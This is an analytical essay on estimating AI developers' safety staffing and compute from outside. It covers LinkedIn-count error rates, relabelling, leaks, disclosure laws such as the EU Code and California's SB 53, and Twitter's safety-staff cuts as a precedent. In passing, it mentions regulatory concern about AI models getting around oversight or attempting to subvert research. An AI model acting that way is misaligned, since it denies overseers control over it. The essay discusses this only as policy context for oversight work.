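Glass.ai's count of 373 safety staff at four developers came without a margin of error. Two rates would show how far off it could be. Precision is the share of the people in the count who really are safety staff, and recall is the share of real safety staff whom the count includes. Together they turn an observed count into an estimate of the true one:

$$\text{true count} = \text{observed count} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

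Multiplying the count by precision removes the people who don't belong in it, and dividing by recall adds the people it missed. Nobody has measured either rate for the 373, so the rates in the table are invented.

| Precision | Recall | True count | Share of 11,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 373 | 3.4% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 261 | 2.4% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 522 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 746 | 6.8% |

The two errors cancel when precision equals recall. If both were 0.6, the total of 373 would be correct, because the crawler would have wrongly included 149 people who did other work and missed 149 who worked on safety. Anthropic complained that 119 is too low for its own staff. If that is right, recall was lower than precision there, but the complaint doesn't show by how much.

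Anyone with Glass.ai's list of names could estimate its precision by picking 100 of the 373 people at random and checking what each person does. If 70 worked on safety, the whole list's precision would probably be between 62 and 78 percent. Recall is harder to estimate because it requires a second list from a different source, such as the bylines on a company's safety papers. If 60 employees had written such papers and the crawler had found 40 of those employees, estimated recall would be 67 percent. That estimate would probably be too high, since people who publish are easier to find than people who maintain filters.

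### Tests of LinkedIn data

Economists have compared staff counts based on LinkedIn with official records, though not for AI safety teams. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied hiring at 5,414 companies using data from Revelio Labs, a firm that builds staff counts from online profiles. About a fifth of the companies also report their headcount to the US market regulator. For these, the correlation between the two sources was 0.756, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For changes from one year to the next it was only 0.576. (Both figures compare logarithms, so that giant companies do not dominate.)

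Some of the disagreement arises because online profiles can include contractors and the official reports do not. But Revelio adjusts its data using headcounts from regulatory filings, which accounts for some of the agreement. Data firms can't make this adjustment for a developer that files no public accounts.

Sorting people by role is even less certain. Raymond and Dillon checked Revelio's counts of software engineers against the number of licences each company had bought for GitHub, a platform where programmers store and review code. The median company had 2.4 licences per engineer, but only 0.9 per person when the count included neighbouring jobs, such as data analysts and quality testers. The correlation between licences and staff was nearly the same under both definitions (0.684 and 0.673), so it could not show which was right. Safety staff are probably harder to classify, because no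 job title in AI safety is nearly as well established as "software engineer".

Raymond and Dillon did measure precision and recall for a simpler task, matching a company's name in one database to the same company in another. A person checked 100 matches made by Revelio's program, and 83 were correct. An AI agent that searched for each company's LinkedIn page had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.99. In a harder test of Revelio's program, they added endings such as "Ltd." to the names of 995 companies, and recall was 0.76. Given these error rates on a simpler task, assuming a precision of 0.7 for identifying safety researchers is not pessimistic.

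Many employees have no LinkedIn profile, or have one that can't be found. *The Missing Link?* (Berry, Maloney and Neumark, 2024) reports that in a pay discrimination case against Oracle, about 55 percent of the employees in the company's records could be matched to a profile. The gender pay gap among the matched employees was similar to the gap in the full records. The paper also finds that LinkedIn gives reasonably reliable figures for the make-up of a workforce by race and gender.

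Outsiders can estimate safety staff's share of a company correctly from incomplete data if LinkedIn covers every group equally well. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 50 work on safety. If an outsider finds 55 percent of each group, safety's estimated share is still 5 percent. If the outsider finds 40 percent of the safety staff and 60 percent of everyone else, the estimate falls to 3.4 percent. Coverage varies between technical fields. *Sampling Bias in LinkedIn* (2016) looked for 1,989 science and engineering graduates of one university and found profiles for 40 percent of them, ranging from 30 percent in biochemistry to 51 percent in information science. Those figures are from 2015 and more people use LinkedIn now, but with a similar gap today, an outsider would miss a larger share of the biologists who test models for weapons risks than of the programmers who train them.

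### Denominators and old profiles

Two estimates of Anthropic's total headcount in July 2024 show how uncertain the denominator can be. LinkedIn's figure was 839. People Data Labs' *Exploring Employee Headcount Accuracy* gives 483, a count that excludes incomplete or implausible profiles. People Data Labs sells its own headcounts, so it has an interest in finding fault with LinkedIn's.

A later figure suggests that Anthropic's true headcount was between the two estimates. Anthropic had about 1,000 employees in November 2024. If growth had continued at the rates the two sources reported, LinkedIn's count would have reached about 1,280 by then and the filtered count about 700. LinkedIn seems to have included many people who did not work at Anthropic, while the filter removed many who did.

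Estimates are less reliable for companies whose names are ordinary words. LinkedIn listed 3,962 employees for Railway, a cloud-computing firm with about 30, because it had matched thousands of Indian railway workers to the firm. A search for "safety" could similarly count fire-safety staff at a data centre. LinkedIn also adds the staff of subsidiaries to the parent company's total, so a tracker has to decide whether to include SpaceX staff in xAI's denominator, and whether someone who lists "Google" as their employer works at Google DeepMind.

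Out-of-date profiles reduce precision when they still list a job someone has left, and reduce recall when new hires have not yet added the job. Entries for past jobs can also change. *Time Travel on Professional Profiles* (Bloom, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compared monthly copies of profiles from 2020 to 2026 and found that 19.7 percent of established US users had rewritten the title or description of a job they had already left. The share was 32 percent among people in technology and information roles, according to Korn Ferry's *The Rise of the Career Revisionist*.

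When people edit past jobs on LinkedIn, they tend to add terms that have since become popular. Additions of AI terms have risen more than sixfold since late 2022, and The Next Web's *Workers are rewriting their LinkedIn histories* reports an estimate that profiles read in 2026 overstate the AI skills people had in 2022 by about 30 percent. If safety titles were overstated by the same amount, a team that grew from 100 to 150 people would seem to have grown from 130 to 150, or by 15 percent instead of 50. A tracker can avoid this by saving profiles each year instead of reconstructing past headcounts from current profiles.

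### Leaks and denials

People inside a company can correct some of these errors, but most insiders see only their own team. Fortune's sources on the Superalignment team, for instance, were better placed to describe that team's shortage of compute than how much compute other teams used. Someone who schedules jobs on the company's chips might know how much compute every team uses, but not which experiments a shortage has prevented.

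Sources also have motives. A former employee may have a grievance, and a current one may want more chips for their team or may own shares that bad publicity would hurt. Their accounts are worth confirming rather than ignoring, because people without strong feelings about a company rarely risk their jobs to talk about it.

Several sources confirm a figure only if they learned it separately. If six people heard it in the same meeting, they can confirm what was said there, but the reporter still has only one source for the figure. Reporters therefore ask each person how they know, try to obtain a document, and ask the company about the exact number before publishing it. The Financial Times could verify OpenAI's leaked accounts because there was a document to check. Kokotajlo's estimate of departures from OpenAI had no supporting document, but outsiders could check it against the names in the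 press. A compute share is harder to confirm this way because there is no list of names to check it against.

A company's denial of an outside estimate is much less informative if the company doesn't give its own number. Anthropic would have had reason to call the estimate of 119 too low whether the true count was 150 or 600, so its denial is almost no evidence of how large the error is. It is some evidence that the estimate was too low, because Anthropic's employees would know if that claim was false and one of them might say so.

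None of the four companies gave a figure, including whichever has the most safety staff, so their silence can't be used to tell them apart. In Mint, Olson argues that having to crawl the web for these numbers suggests that safety may not be the priority the companies say it is. There is a reasonable argument for this if publishing has no downside. The company with the most safety staff should then want to publish its figure, the second-best would look bad unless it published too, and so on until only the worst was silent. But the companies are secretive about much else, including their training data, so they may have other reasons for withholding these figures.

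Reporters could get more information from a reluctant company by asking it to confirm a minimum number of safety staff. A developer with 400 safety staff could confirm that it has more than 200 without revealing much to competitors. A refusal to confirm even that would be more informative than a refusal to give the exact number.

Figures that companies volunteer tend to overstate safety capacity, because companies choose which ones to release. If safety's weekly share of compute averages 6 percent and typically varies by 2 points either way, a company that measured ten weeks and published only the highest would report about 9 percent.

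### Three uses of an estimate

Despite these errors, outside estimates are good enough to establish an order of magnitude. If a third of the 11,000 employees were safety staff, there would be about 3,700 of them, and Glass.ai would have missed nine out of ten, even if everyone it found was correctly identified. Such a broad search is unlikely to have missed that many. The conclusion that specialist safety staff are a small minority is therefore fairly reliable, although it leaves out engineers who spend part of their week on safety.

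Changes within one company are harder to measure, but an error that stays the same from year to year does no harm. Let $k$ be precision divided by recall. If $k$ is constant, it cancels out of the growth rate:

$$\frac{\text{observed}_{2026}}{\text{observed}_{2025}} = \frac{\text{true}_{2026}/k}{\text{true}_{2025}/k} = \frac{\text{true}_{2026}}{\text{true}_{2025}}$$

The factor $k$ does not cancel when someone compares two companies, because each company has its own $k$. In this invented example, the crawler finds half of one company's safety staff and 90 percent of the other's, and wrongly includes nobody.

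| | True count, 2025 | True count, 2026 | Share found | Observed, 2025 | Observed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 | 120 | 50% | 50 | 60 |
| Company B | 80 | 80 | 90% | 72 | 72 |

An outsider would correctly conclude that company A's safety staff had grown by 20 percent and company B's had not grown, but would wrongly rank company B first in both years.

The two counts of Anthropic's employees in 2024 fit this pattern. They differed enormously in size, but LinkedIn's showed growth of 89 percent in six months and the filtered one 75 percent. Such estimates are good enough to show that the company was growing very fast, but not to detect a cut of 10 percent. The weaker correlation that Raymond and Dillon found for yearly changes is another reason not to read much into small changes.

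Even the direction of a small change can be uncertain. The Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* (2026) gives two estimates of the change in US employment in September 2025. ADP, which runs payrolls for other companies, reported a loss of 32,000 jobs, while Revelio, which uses online profiles, estimated a gain of 60,000. The 92,000 gap is less than a tenth of one percent of all US jobs, so two sources could almost agree on the total and still disagree about whether it rose or fell.

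The error also stops being constant when a company changes how its staff appear to outsiders. If it gives its safety evaluators the title "member of technical staff", a crawler will find fewer of them. Employees might also remove team names from their profiles after a leak investigation, or because recruiters keep calling. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff throughout, and these edits reduce recall from 80 to 50 percent. The observed count drops from 80 to 50, which looks like a cut of more than a third. If the counts for the company's other teams fell in the same month, people probably edited their profiles, whereas a real cut to safety would show up mainly in the safety count.

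Ranking developers by safety staff requires the most accurate estimates. In the first table, the correction factor ranged from 0.7 to 2. If it can differ that much between two developers, an outsider can be sure that one has more safety staff only if its observed count is nearly three times the other's. Glass.ai found 119 at Anthropic, only 1.4 times the average of about 85 at the other three. Anthropic may well have the largest safety staff of the four, but the count does not establish it.

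Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together, because one can make up for the weaknesses of another. This works best when the metrics come from separate sources. If people stop updating their LinkedIn profiles, for example, a staff count and a retention rate calculated from those profiles will both become inaccurate, but a record of chip use will not.

### Relabelling

Once investors or regulators watch a ratio, companies have a reason to improve the ratio itself. A company with 1,000 employees and 50 safety staff could double its share from 5 to 10 percent by renaming a group of 50 reliability engineers "safety engineering". It could also replace 200 support staff with contractors, which would raise the share from 5 to 6.3 percent without changing the safety team. Neither change has to be dishonest. Reliability engineers do prevent some harm, and their manager may sincerely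 think the new name fits the job better.

Individuals can inflate the count without their employer's help. Bloom and colleagues found a sharp rise in AI-related language in profile edits since 2022, and a recent decline in language about diversity. If "AI safety" becomes a good thing to have on a profile, more people will use it to describe work they already do.

AI research has already had this problem with its tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks were measuring something other than safety. It combined many language models' scores on standard ability tests into a single capability score, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated closely, including a popular test of truthfulness. A company can report progress in safety on such a benchmark simply by releasing a more capable model. The paper recommended that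 anyone proposing a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. In 2025, some of the same researchers released MASK, a test designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Larger models were more accurate on it but no more honest.

The equivalent check for staff is to ask what a newly labelled safety team did the year before. If its members are still working on the same projects with the same targets, only the team's label has changed. A developer could make such relabelling easy to see by publishing its definition of safety staff and, whenever that changes, reporting the count under both the old and new definitions for at least a year.

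American nursing homes are a useful precedent because the figure being tracked was also a staffing level. For years, the federal government rated homes partly on staffing numbers that the homes reported themselves, then switched to payroll records. Jordan Rau, who analysed the new data for Kaiser Health News in 2018, found that seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the payroll method, by 12 percent on average. A 12 percent error would be small for a count of AI safety staff, but this one arose even though everyone agreed on what a nurse was and the government inspected the homes.

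### Do the indicators predict safety?

Even a perfect count would matter only if it were related to how safe a developer's models are. No published study appears to link headcount, compute share, budget, authority or attrition at AI developers to safety outcomes.

Hospital studies show that such a link can exist for staffing. Linda Aiken and colleagues (2002) studied surgical patients at 168 hospitals in Pennsylvania and found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with a 7 percent increase in the odds of dying within 30 days. Hospitals with more nurses might be better in other ways, so this alone doesn't prove that nurses made the difference. Stronger evidence comes from the Australian state of Queensland, which set a minimum nurse-to-patient ratio for some of its hospitals in 2016. Matthew McHugh and colleagues (2021) found that mortality fell at those hospitals afterwards,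 but not at comparison hospitals.

The comparison with AI is loose. Nurses care for many patients with similar needs, and hospitals record every death, whereas an AI safety team may spend a year trying to prevent something that has never happened. Adding another alignment researcher could make a great difference or none, depending on whether the problem is one that more people can solve.

There are also too few developers for a study like Aiken's. With only the four companies Glass.ai covered, the correlation between safety staffing and incidents would have to be stronger than 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. With nine companies, it would have to be stronger than about 0.67. The correlation could also be positive even if safety staff reduce incidents, because a company with more dangerous models may hire more safety staff and still have more incidents.

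With so few companies to compare, a developer could run an experiment on its own teams. It could plant known faults in a hundred pieces of AI-generated research code, randomly assign one reviewer to half of them and three to the rest, and compare how many faults the single reviewers and the groups of three catch. The result would cover only one kind of safety work, but it would be the first direct measurement of what an extra safety employee achieves in that work.

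## What disclosure rules require and what they have revealed elsewhere

Outside estimates would matter much less if developers had to report their safety staff, compute and spending. None of the main rules in force in December 2026 makes them publish these figures. Some rules require a developer to give safety enough resources or to say who is responsible for it, and a regulator could use those requirements to ask for the figures.

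### Who decides what is enough

In May 2024 leading AI companies agreed to the voluntary commitments in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later. The law firm Freshfields summarises one of them as developing and reviewing internal governance frameworks and "assigning sufficient resources to do so". On that wording, the resources are for running the governance framework, so a company could keep the promise with a small policy office and no alignment researchers. The companies also agreed to be open about how they carry out the commitments, but each decides for itself what is sufficient, and nobody is responsible for checking.

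The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The Code's safety chapter covers the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Measure 8.2, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a developer's management to oversee whether the people responsible for managing severe risks get appropriate resources. The resources it lists are staff, money, computing power and access to information, so it covers three of the five indicators of safety capacity. But it sets no minimum and doesn't require the company to report any amounts. A board might well comply by looking at the safety team's compute once a year and recording that it seemed appropriate.

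The AI Office, the EU body that supervises these developers, can still learn something about resources from the report that a developer must give it by the time a model goes on the market. The report must describe the access and other resources that internal and external evaluators had. The developer may redact it only where national security law requires this. The report would cover, for example, a team that tests whether a model can help with biological weapons, but not necessarily one that does alignment research.

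The other way depends on how one reads the Code. Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep track of "key decisions" that form part of their risk mitigation and to provide evidence of them on request. The Code's glossary counts governance, including the commitment that contains Measure 8.2, as mitigation. The AI Office could therefore presumably ask how much compute a company gave its safety team and how it decided on that amount. A developer might object that Measure 10.1's list of required documents covers model architecture, evaluations and safeguards but not budgets.

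The public sees much less. Developers have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information and recalling models, start on 2 August 2026. Using these powers requires staff, and the Code's lead drafters called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, in a statement the Institute reproduces. With 15 companies to supervise, that would be about seven people per company to examine everything from test results to security.

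### An executive outside research

The Code is more detailed about authority than about resources. It counts a developer's responsibilities as clearly defined if they are divided as follows. A board committee or independent body oversees risk management, and the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one other executive monitors how those risks are managed and "must not also be responsible" for research or product development. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, tells the board whether these arrangements are working.

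OpenAI put research and safety under one vice president in July 2026. The Code allows this, since under it whoever runs research should also deal with the risks that research creates. But that person could not also be the independent monitor. OpenAI would need another executive in that role, which it may already have, or would have to show that it meets the measure another way.

Each model's report must also explain how the developer decided to go ahead with the model. This should help the AI Office see who approved a release, but a model that never reaches the market presumably needs no such report. The Office may therefore learn least about cases like GPT-6.1 Astra, where somebody stopped a release.

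The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Such a survey would be a rare attempt to measure culture, which none of the five indicators measures directly. Another example is not dismissing or otherwise punishing people who give the authorities information about severe risks. That might not help someone in the position of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, because much of that dispute concerned contacts with outside researchers rather than the authorities.

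### State laws, an accord and evaluators on site

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including their internal governance. The law, as quoted by Chan and colleagues, requires developers to describe how they handle risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A good description would include how many people check the work of AI agents, but the law doesn't require that number.

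SB 53 could nevertheless give legal force to a number that a developer volunteers, because it forbids materially false statements about whether the developer follows its framework. Suppose a framework promises that 5 percent of employees will work on security. If the share fell to 2 percent and the company still claimed to be keeping the promise, California's attorney general could presumably sue. The legal risk gives developers a reason to keep numbers out of their frameworks.

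New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but only takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An audit could show whether a safety team has the people and chips its employer claims, but only if the auditor examines personnel and computing records.

Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, so it concerns authority more than resources. A company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

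Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. METR's "employee-like access" at Anthropic might let it count safety staff, since employees can usually look up a colleague's team. Anthropic also wants outside evaluators to monitor its measures of compute use, which could make compute share the first of the five indicators that anyone outside a developer regularly checks. OpenAI's arrangement looks less promising because the published terms mention neither staff lists nor compute ledgers.

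| Instrument | What it covers | Who sees the information | Who checks it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | "Sufficient resources" for governance | The public, as far as each company chooses | Nobody | Voluntary |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Staff, money, compute and authority, without required figures | AI Office; the public gets summaries | AI Office | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
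| California SB 53 | Authority, as part of internal governance | The public; the state gets incident reports | Attorney general can sue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | The public and the state | The state | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Depends on what its audits examine | Auditors, at least | Auditors | Audits start in 2028 |
| White House accord | Authority, through controls and a board committee | The company and its auditor | The auditor | Voluntary |
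| Embedded evaluators | Nothing specified on staff or budgets | The evaluators; the public sees part | The evaluators | Agreed in autumn 2026 |

### Twitter's safety staff before and after the cuts

Social media companies have had to disclose more. In June 2023, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, ordered X Corp to explain how Twitter (now X) dealt with online hate. Its questions included how many safety staff Twitter had on 27 October 2022, the day before Musk's takeover, and on 31 May 2023. eSafety published the answers in *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024).

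| Staff | October 2022 | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety engineers, worldwide | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Trust and safety staff, worldwide | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety staff, Asia-Pacific | 111 | 61 | −45% |
| Trust and safety staff, Australia | 1 | 0 | −100% |
| Moderators employed by Twitter, worldwide | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators, worldwide | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
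| Moderators employed by Twitter, Asia-Pacific | 39 | 27 | −31% |
| Contract moderators, Asia-Pacific | 2,014 | 1,868 | −7% |
| Public policy staff, worldwide | 68 | 15 | −78% |
| Public policy staff, Asia-Pacific | 15 | 4 | −73% |
| Public policy staff, Australia | 3 | 0 | −100% |

Twitter cut its trust and safety staff by 30 percent overall, but the breakdown by role showed that it lost 80 percent of its safety engineers and only 13 percent of its moderators. An AI developer that published only a total could lose most of its alignment researchers without outsiders noticing, especially if it was also hiring people to review flagged conversations.

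The distinction between employees and contractors also matters. Twitter cut the moderators it employed directly by more than half, a reduction of 56 people, but it lost 308 contract moderators over the same period.

The regulator's unclear categories also make the figures hard to interpret. X Corp reported 111 trust and safety staff in the Asia-Pacific region, including contractors, but 2,053 moderators there. The regional trust and safety figure must therefore exclude most moderators, while the worldwide figure of 4,062 is large enough to include them all. Trust and safety staff in the region fell by 45 percent under the narrow definition, but by about 10 percent if moderators are included at both dates.

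X Corp reported zero staff working solely on hateful conduct on both dates, and explained that a broader team covered it together with related policies. This is like a developer's claim that safety is embedded across its teams. A zero is accurate in such a case, but it doesn't show how much work the broader team does on the problem.

### How the press estimates compare

While Twitter was making the cuts, journalists had only leaks and a few public statements to rely on. In November 2022, Platformer's *Elon only trusts Elon* reported that about 4,400 of roughly 5,500 contractors had lost their jobs, in areas including moderation, recruiting, advertising sales and real estate. Fortune (2022) quoted a researcher, Roberts, who warned that many contractors did work other than moderation but that "almost all moderation agents are contractors". X Corp's figures later supported the claim about moderators,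 showing that 96 percent of Twitter's moderators were contractors in October 2022.

Platformer's estimate is harder to reconcile with those figures. If 2,613 of the 5,500 contractors were moderators, about 2,890 did other work. Even if all of those lost their jobs, the remaining 1,500 or so of the estimated 4,400 job cuts would have been moderators, yet X Corp reported a drop of only 308. Twitter may have replaced some 1,200 moderators by May, the 5,500 may have left out moderators who worked for outside suppliers, or the estimate may have been too high. X Corp gave figures for only two dates, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

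Another estimate was lower than the eventual cuts. Yoel Roth, who had led trust and safety at Twitter, put the cut to the team's full-time staff at 15 percent, according to a different Fortune (2022) article. That may have been accurate for the first round of layoffs, but more followed, and by May Twitter had lost 52 percent of the moderators it employed directly and 80 percent of its safety engineers.

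After a later round of cuts, the new head of trust and safety, Ella Irwin, said that "thousands of people" still moderated content and that she had not cut the teams doing this work daily (*The Express Tribune's Twitter further cuts staff overseeing global content moderation*). Twitter still had 2,356 moderators in May, so her number was right. But she mentioned only moderators, and the deepest cuts were to other staff.

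### Slower replies and a reluctant company

eSafety also asked how quickly Twitter responded to reports of hateful conduct. After the takeover, the median time rose from 10 to 12 hours for tweets and from 16 to 28 hours for direct messages. eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* points out that this coincided with the staff cuts.

Fewer staff may well have caused some of the delay, but the workload had also changed. X Corp counted about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct in the nine months before the takeover and 830,000 in the seven months after it, about 23 percent more per day. Twitter had also reinstated thousands of banned accounts. Data from one company over two periods can't separate these effects. Asking about staff and response times in the same notice was still a good idea, and a regulator could similarly ask an AI developer about its staff and how long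 it takes to fix a reported safety fault.

X Corp received two extensions to answer the notice, and eSafety still found some of its responses "incorrect, significantly incomplete or irrelevant". The company later supplied some of the missing information. The figures became public in January 2024, seven months after the notice, and by then they were more than seven months old. AI developers hire so quickly that a figure that old would date from when the company was considerably smaller.

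The penalties are also modest for a large company. eSafety fined X Corp A$610,500 over an earlier notice about child abuse material. X Corp did not pay and challenged the fine in court. Twitter had cut 224 safety engineers, and if each cost A$300,000 a year, the fine would cover about two of them for a year.

eSafety can order a company to report at regular intervals as well as once. Regular reports would show when cuts happened, but they would still contain the company's own figures. eSafety judged whether X Corp had answered its questions, and its published findings mention no check against payroll records.

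### Counting moderators by language

Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to report every six months on the staff they assign to content moderation in each official EU language, including their qualifications and training. The language breakdown is useful because moderators who read only English cannot judge a threat in Latvian, no matter how many of them a platform employs.

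The figures are also hard to compare, because Article 42 doesn't say how to count people who speak several languages. Suppose a platform has 100 moderators. All work in English, 30 also work in German and another 20 also work in French. If the platform counts each person under every language, it reports 100 for English, 30 for German and 20 for French, which adds up to 150. If it counts each person once and puts the bilingual staff under their second language, the English figure falls to 50 and the others stay the same.

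Standard forms can solve part of this problem. The European Commission adopted common templates for these reports in November 2024, and platforms had to start collecting data for them in July 2025.

AI developers would need to break down their safety staff by expertise rather than language. A safety staff of 200 that includes no biologists will struggle to judge whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Regulators should also decide in advance how to count someone who works on both biological and cyber risks.

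### Designs for AI developers

The simplest design is for every developer to publish a few ratios each year. Developers could report full-time-equivalent safety staff by kind of work, listing employees and contractors separately, and give research staff and total staff as denominators. They should include the previous year's figures under the same definitions. Twitter's regional figures show why the categories ought to add up to the total.

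Confidential reports to a government would allow more detail. Chan and colleagues name four promising candidates for such reports: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the distribution of compute, and compute's share of research spending. They do not include headcount, but they recommend that companies track it themselves and that outsiders estimate it from public sources. Companies should probably have to report their safety headcount as well, because outside estimates of it are so poor.

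The government could then publish industry totals, but these protect secrets poorly when there are so few developers. If four companies have 600 safety staff in total and one of them has 250, that company can work out that the other three have 350 combined. With only two companies, each could work out the other's exact number. The government could instead publish a median, or tell each developer privately how it compares with the rest.

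Auditors could check figures without publishing them. An auditor could pick 50 people at random from a developer's list of safety staff, ask what each has worked on in the past month and report how many belonged on the list. The public might see only a statement that the count was accurate to within 10 percent. But the auditor must also be free to publish an unfavourable finding without the company's confirmation, which OpenAI's assessors sometimes need.

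Public ratios, confidential reports and audits all need standard definitions. Chan and colleagues warn that combining or comparing companies' figures could be misleading unless they are collected the same way. They suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect data under a standard procedure, and note that tax law already has standard definitions of research and development. For safety staff, a regulator could start with the definitions in the Future of Life Institute's survey.

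Public headcounts combined with confidential compute reports would probably be the best place to start. Headcounts reveal fairly little that competitors could copy, and employees can spot errors in them more easily. Compute figures are more sensitive, and outsiders can do little with them without knowing how the company classified each computing job.

### Objections to disclosure

Developers can reasonably object that these figures would help competitors. Chan and colleagues note that many of them stopped disclosing the compute used for their largest training runs in 2024. A ratio reveals less than an amount, but if a company also publishes its accounts, readers have most of what they need to calculate the amount. Still, a rival that learned how much Anthropic spends on safety compute would not learn any of its methods. Publishing compute figures a year late would protect companies further.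 If a developer's compute doubles every six months, its total from a year ago is a quarter of its current total, but its safety share may have changed very little.

Security is a better reason for keeping some details private. Knowing that only three people guard a company's most valuable model would help a thief, and a list of names would help spies decide whom to approach. A public ratio doesn't require either detail, and a regulator that needs the number of security staff can receive it confidentially. The regulator then has to protect that information, so it shouldn't collect names or job details it doesn't plan to use.

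Gaming is harder to prevent, because a company can relabel existing staff as safety staff. X Corp could have labeled ten members of its broader team as dedicated to hateful conduct instead of reporting that it had no such staff. An auditor who asked about their earlier work would probably notice. Companies also have less reason to relabel staff when they only have to publish a ratio than when they have to reach a minimum. Chan and colleagues see a similar problem with reports on automation, because companies might understate their level of automation to avoid government intervention.

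Reporting headcount looks like a small burden. If managers at a company of 5,300 employees spent ten minutes classifying each person, the work would take about 880 hours, or roughly half a year of one employee's time. Classifying compute would take more effort, because a large developer runs many jobs, often with mixed purposes. Small developers could report less, as the EU Code already allows for its reports on models.

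Disclosure could also lead some developers to do less safety work. A developer that uses 12 percent of its research compute for safety might learn that its competitors use 3 percent and decide that it can use less. Publishing only the industry median would not prevent this, since the developer could compare the median with its own share. The same figures would give customers, recruits and legislators a reason to press the other developers to do more, but the first developer could make its cut before that pressure had any effect.
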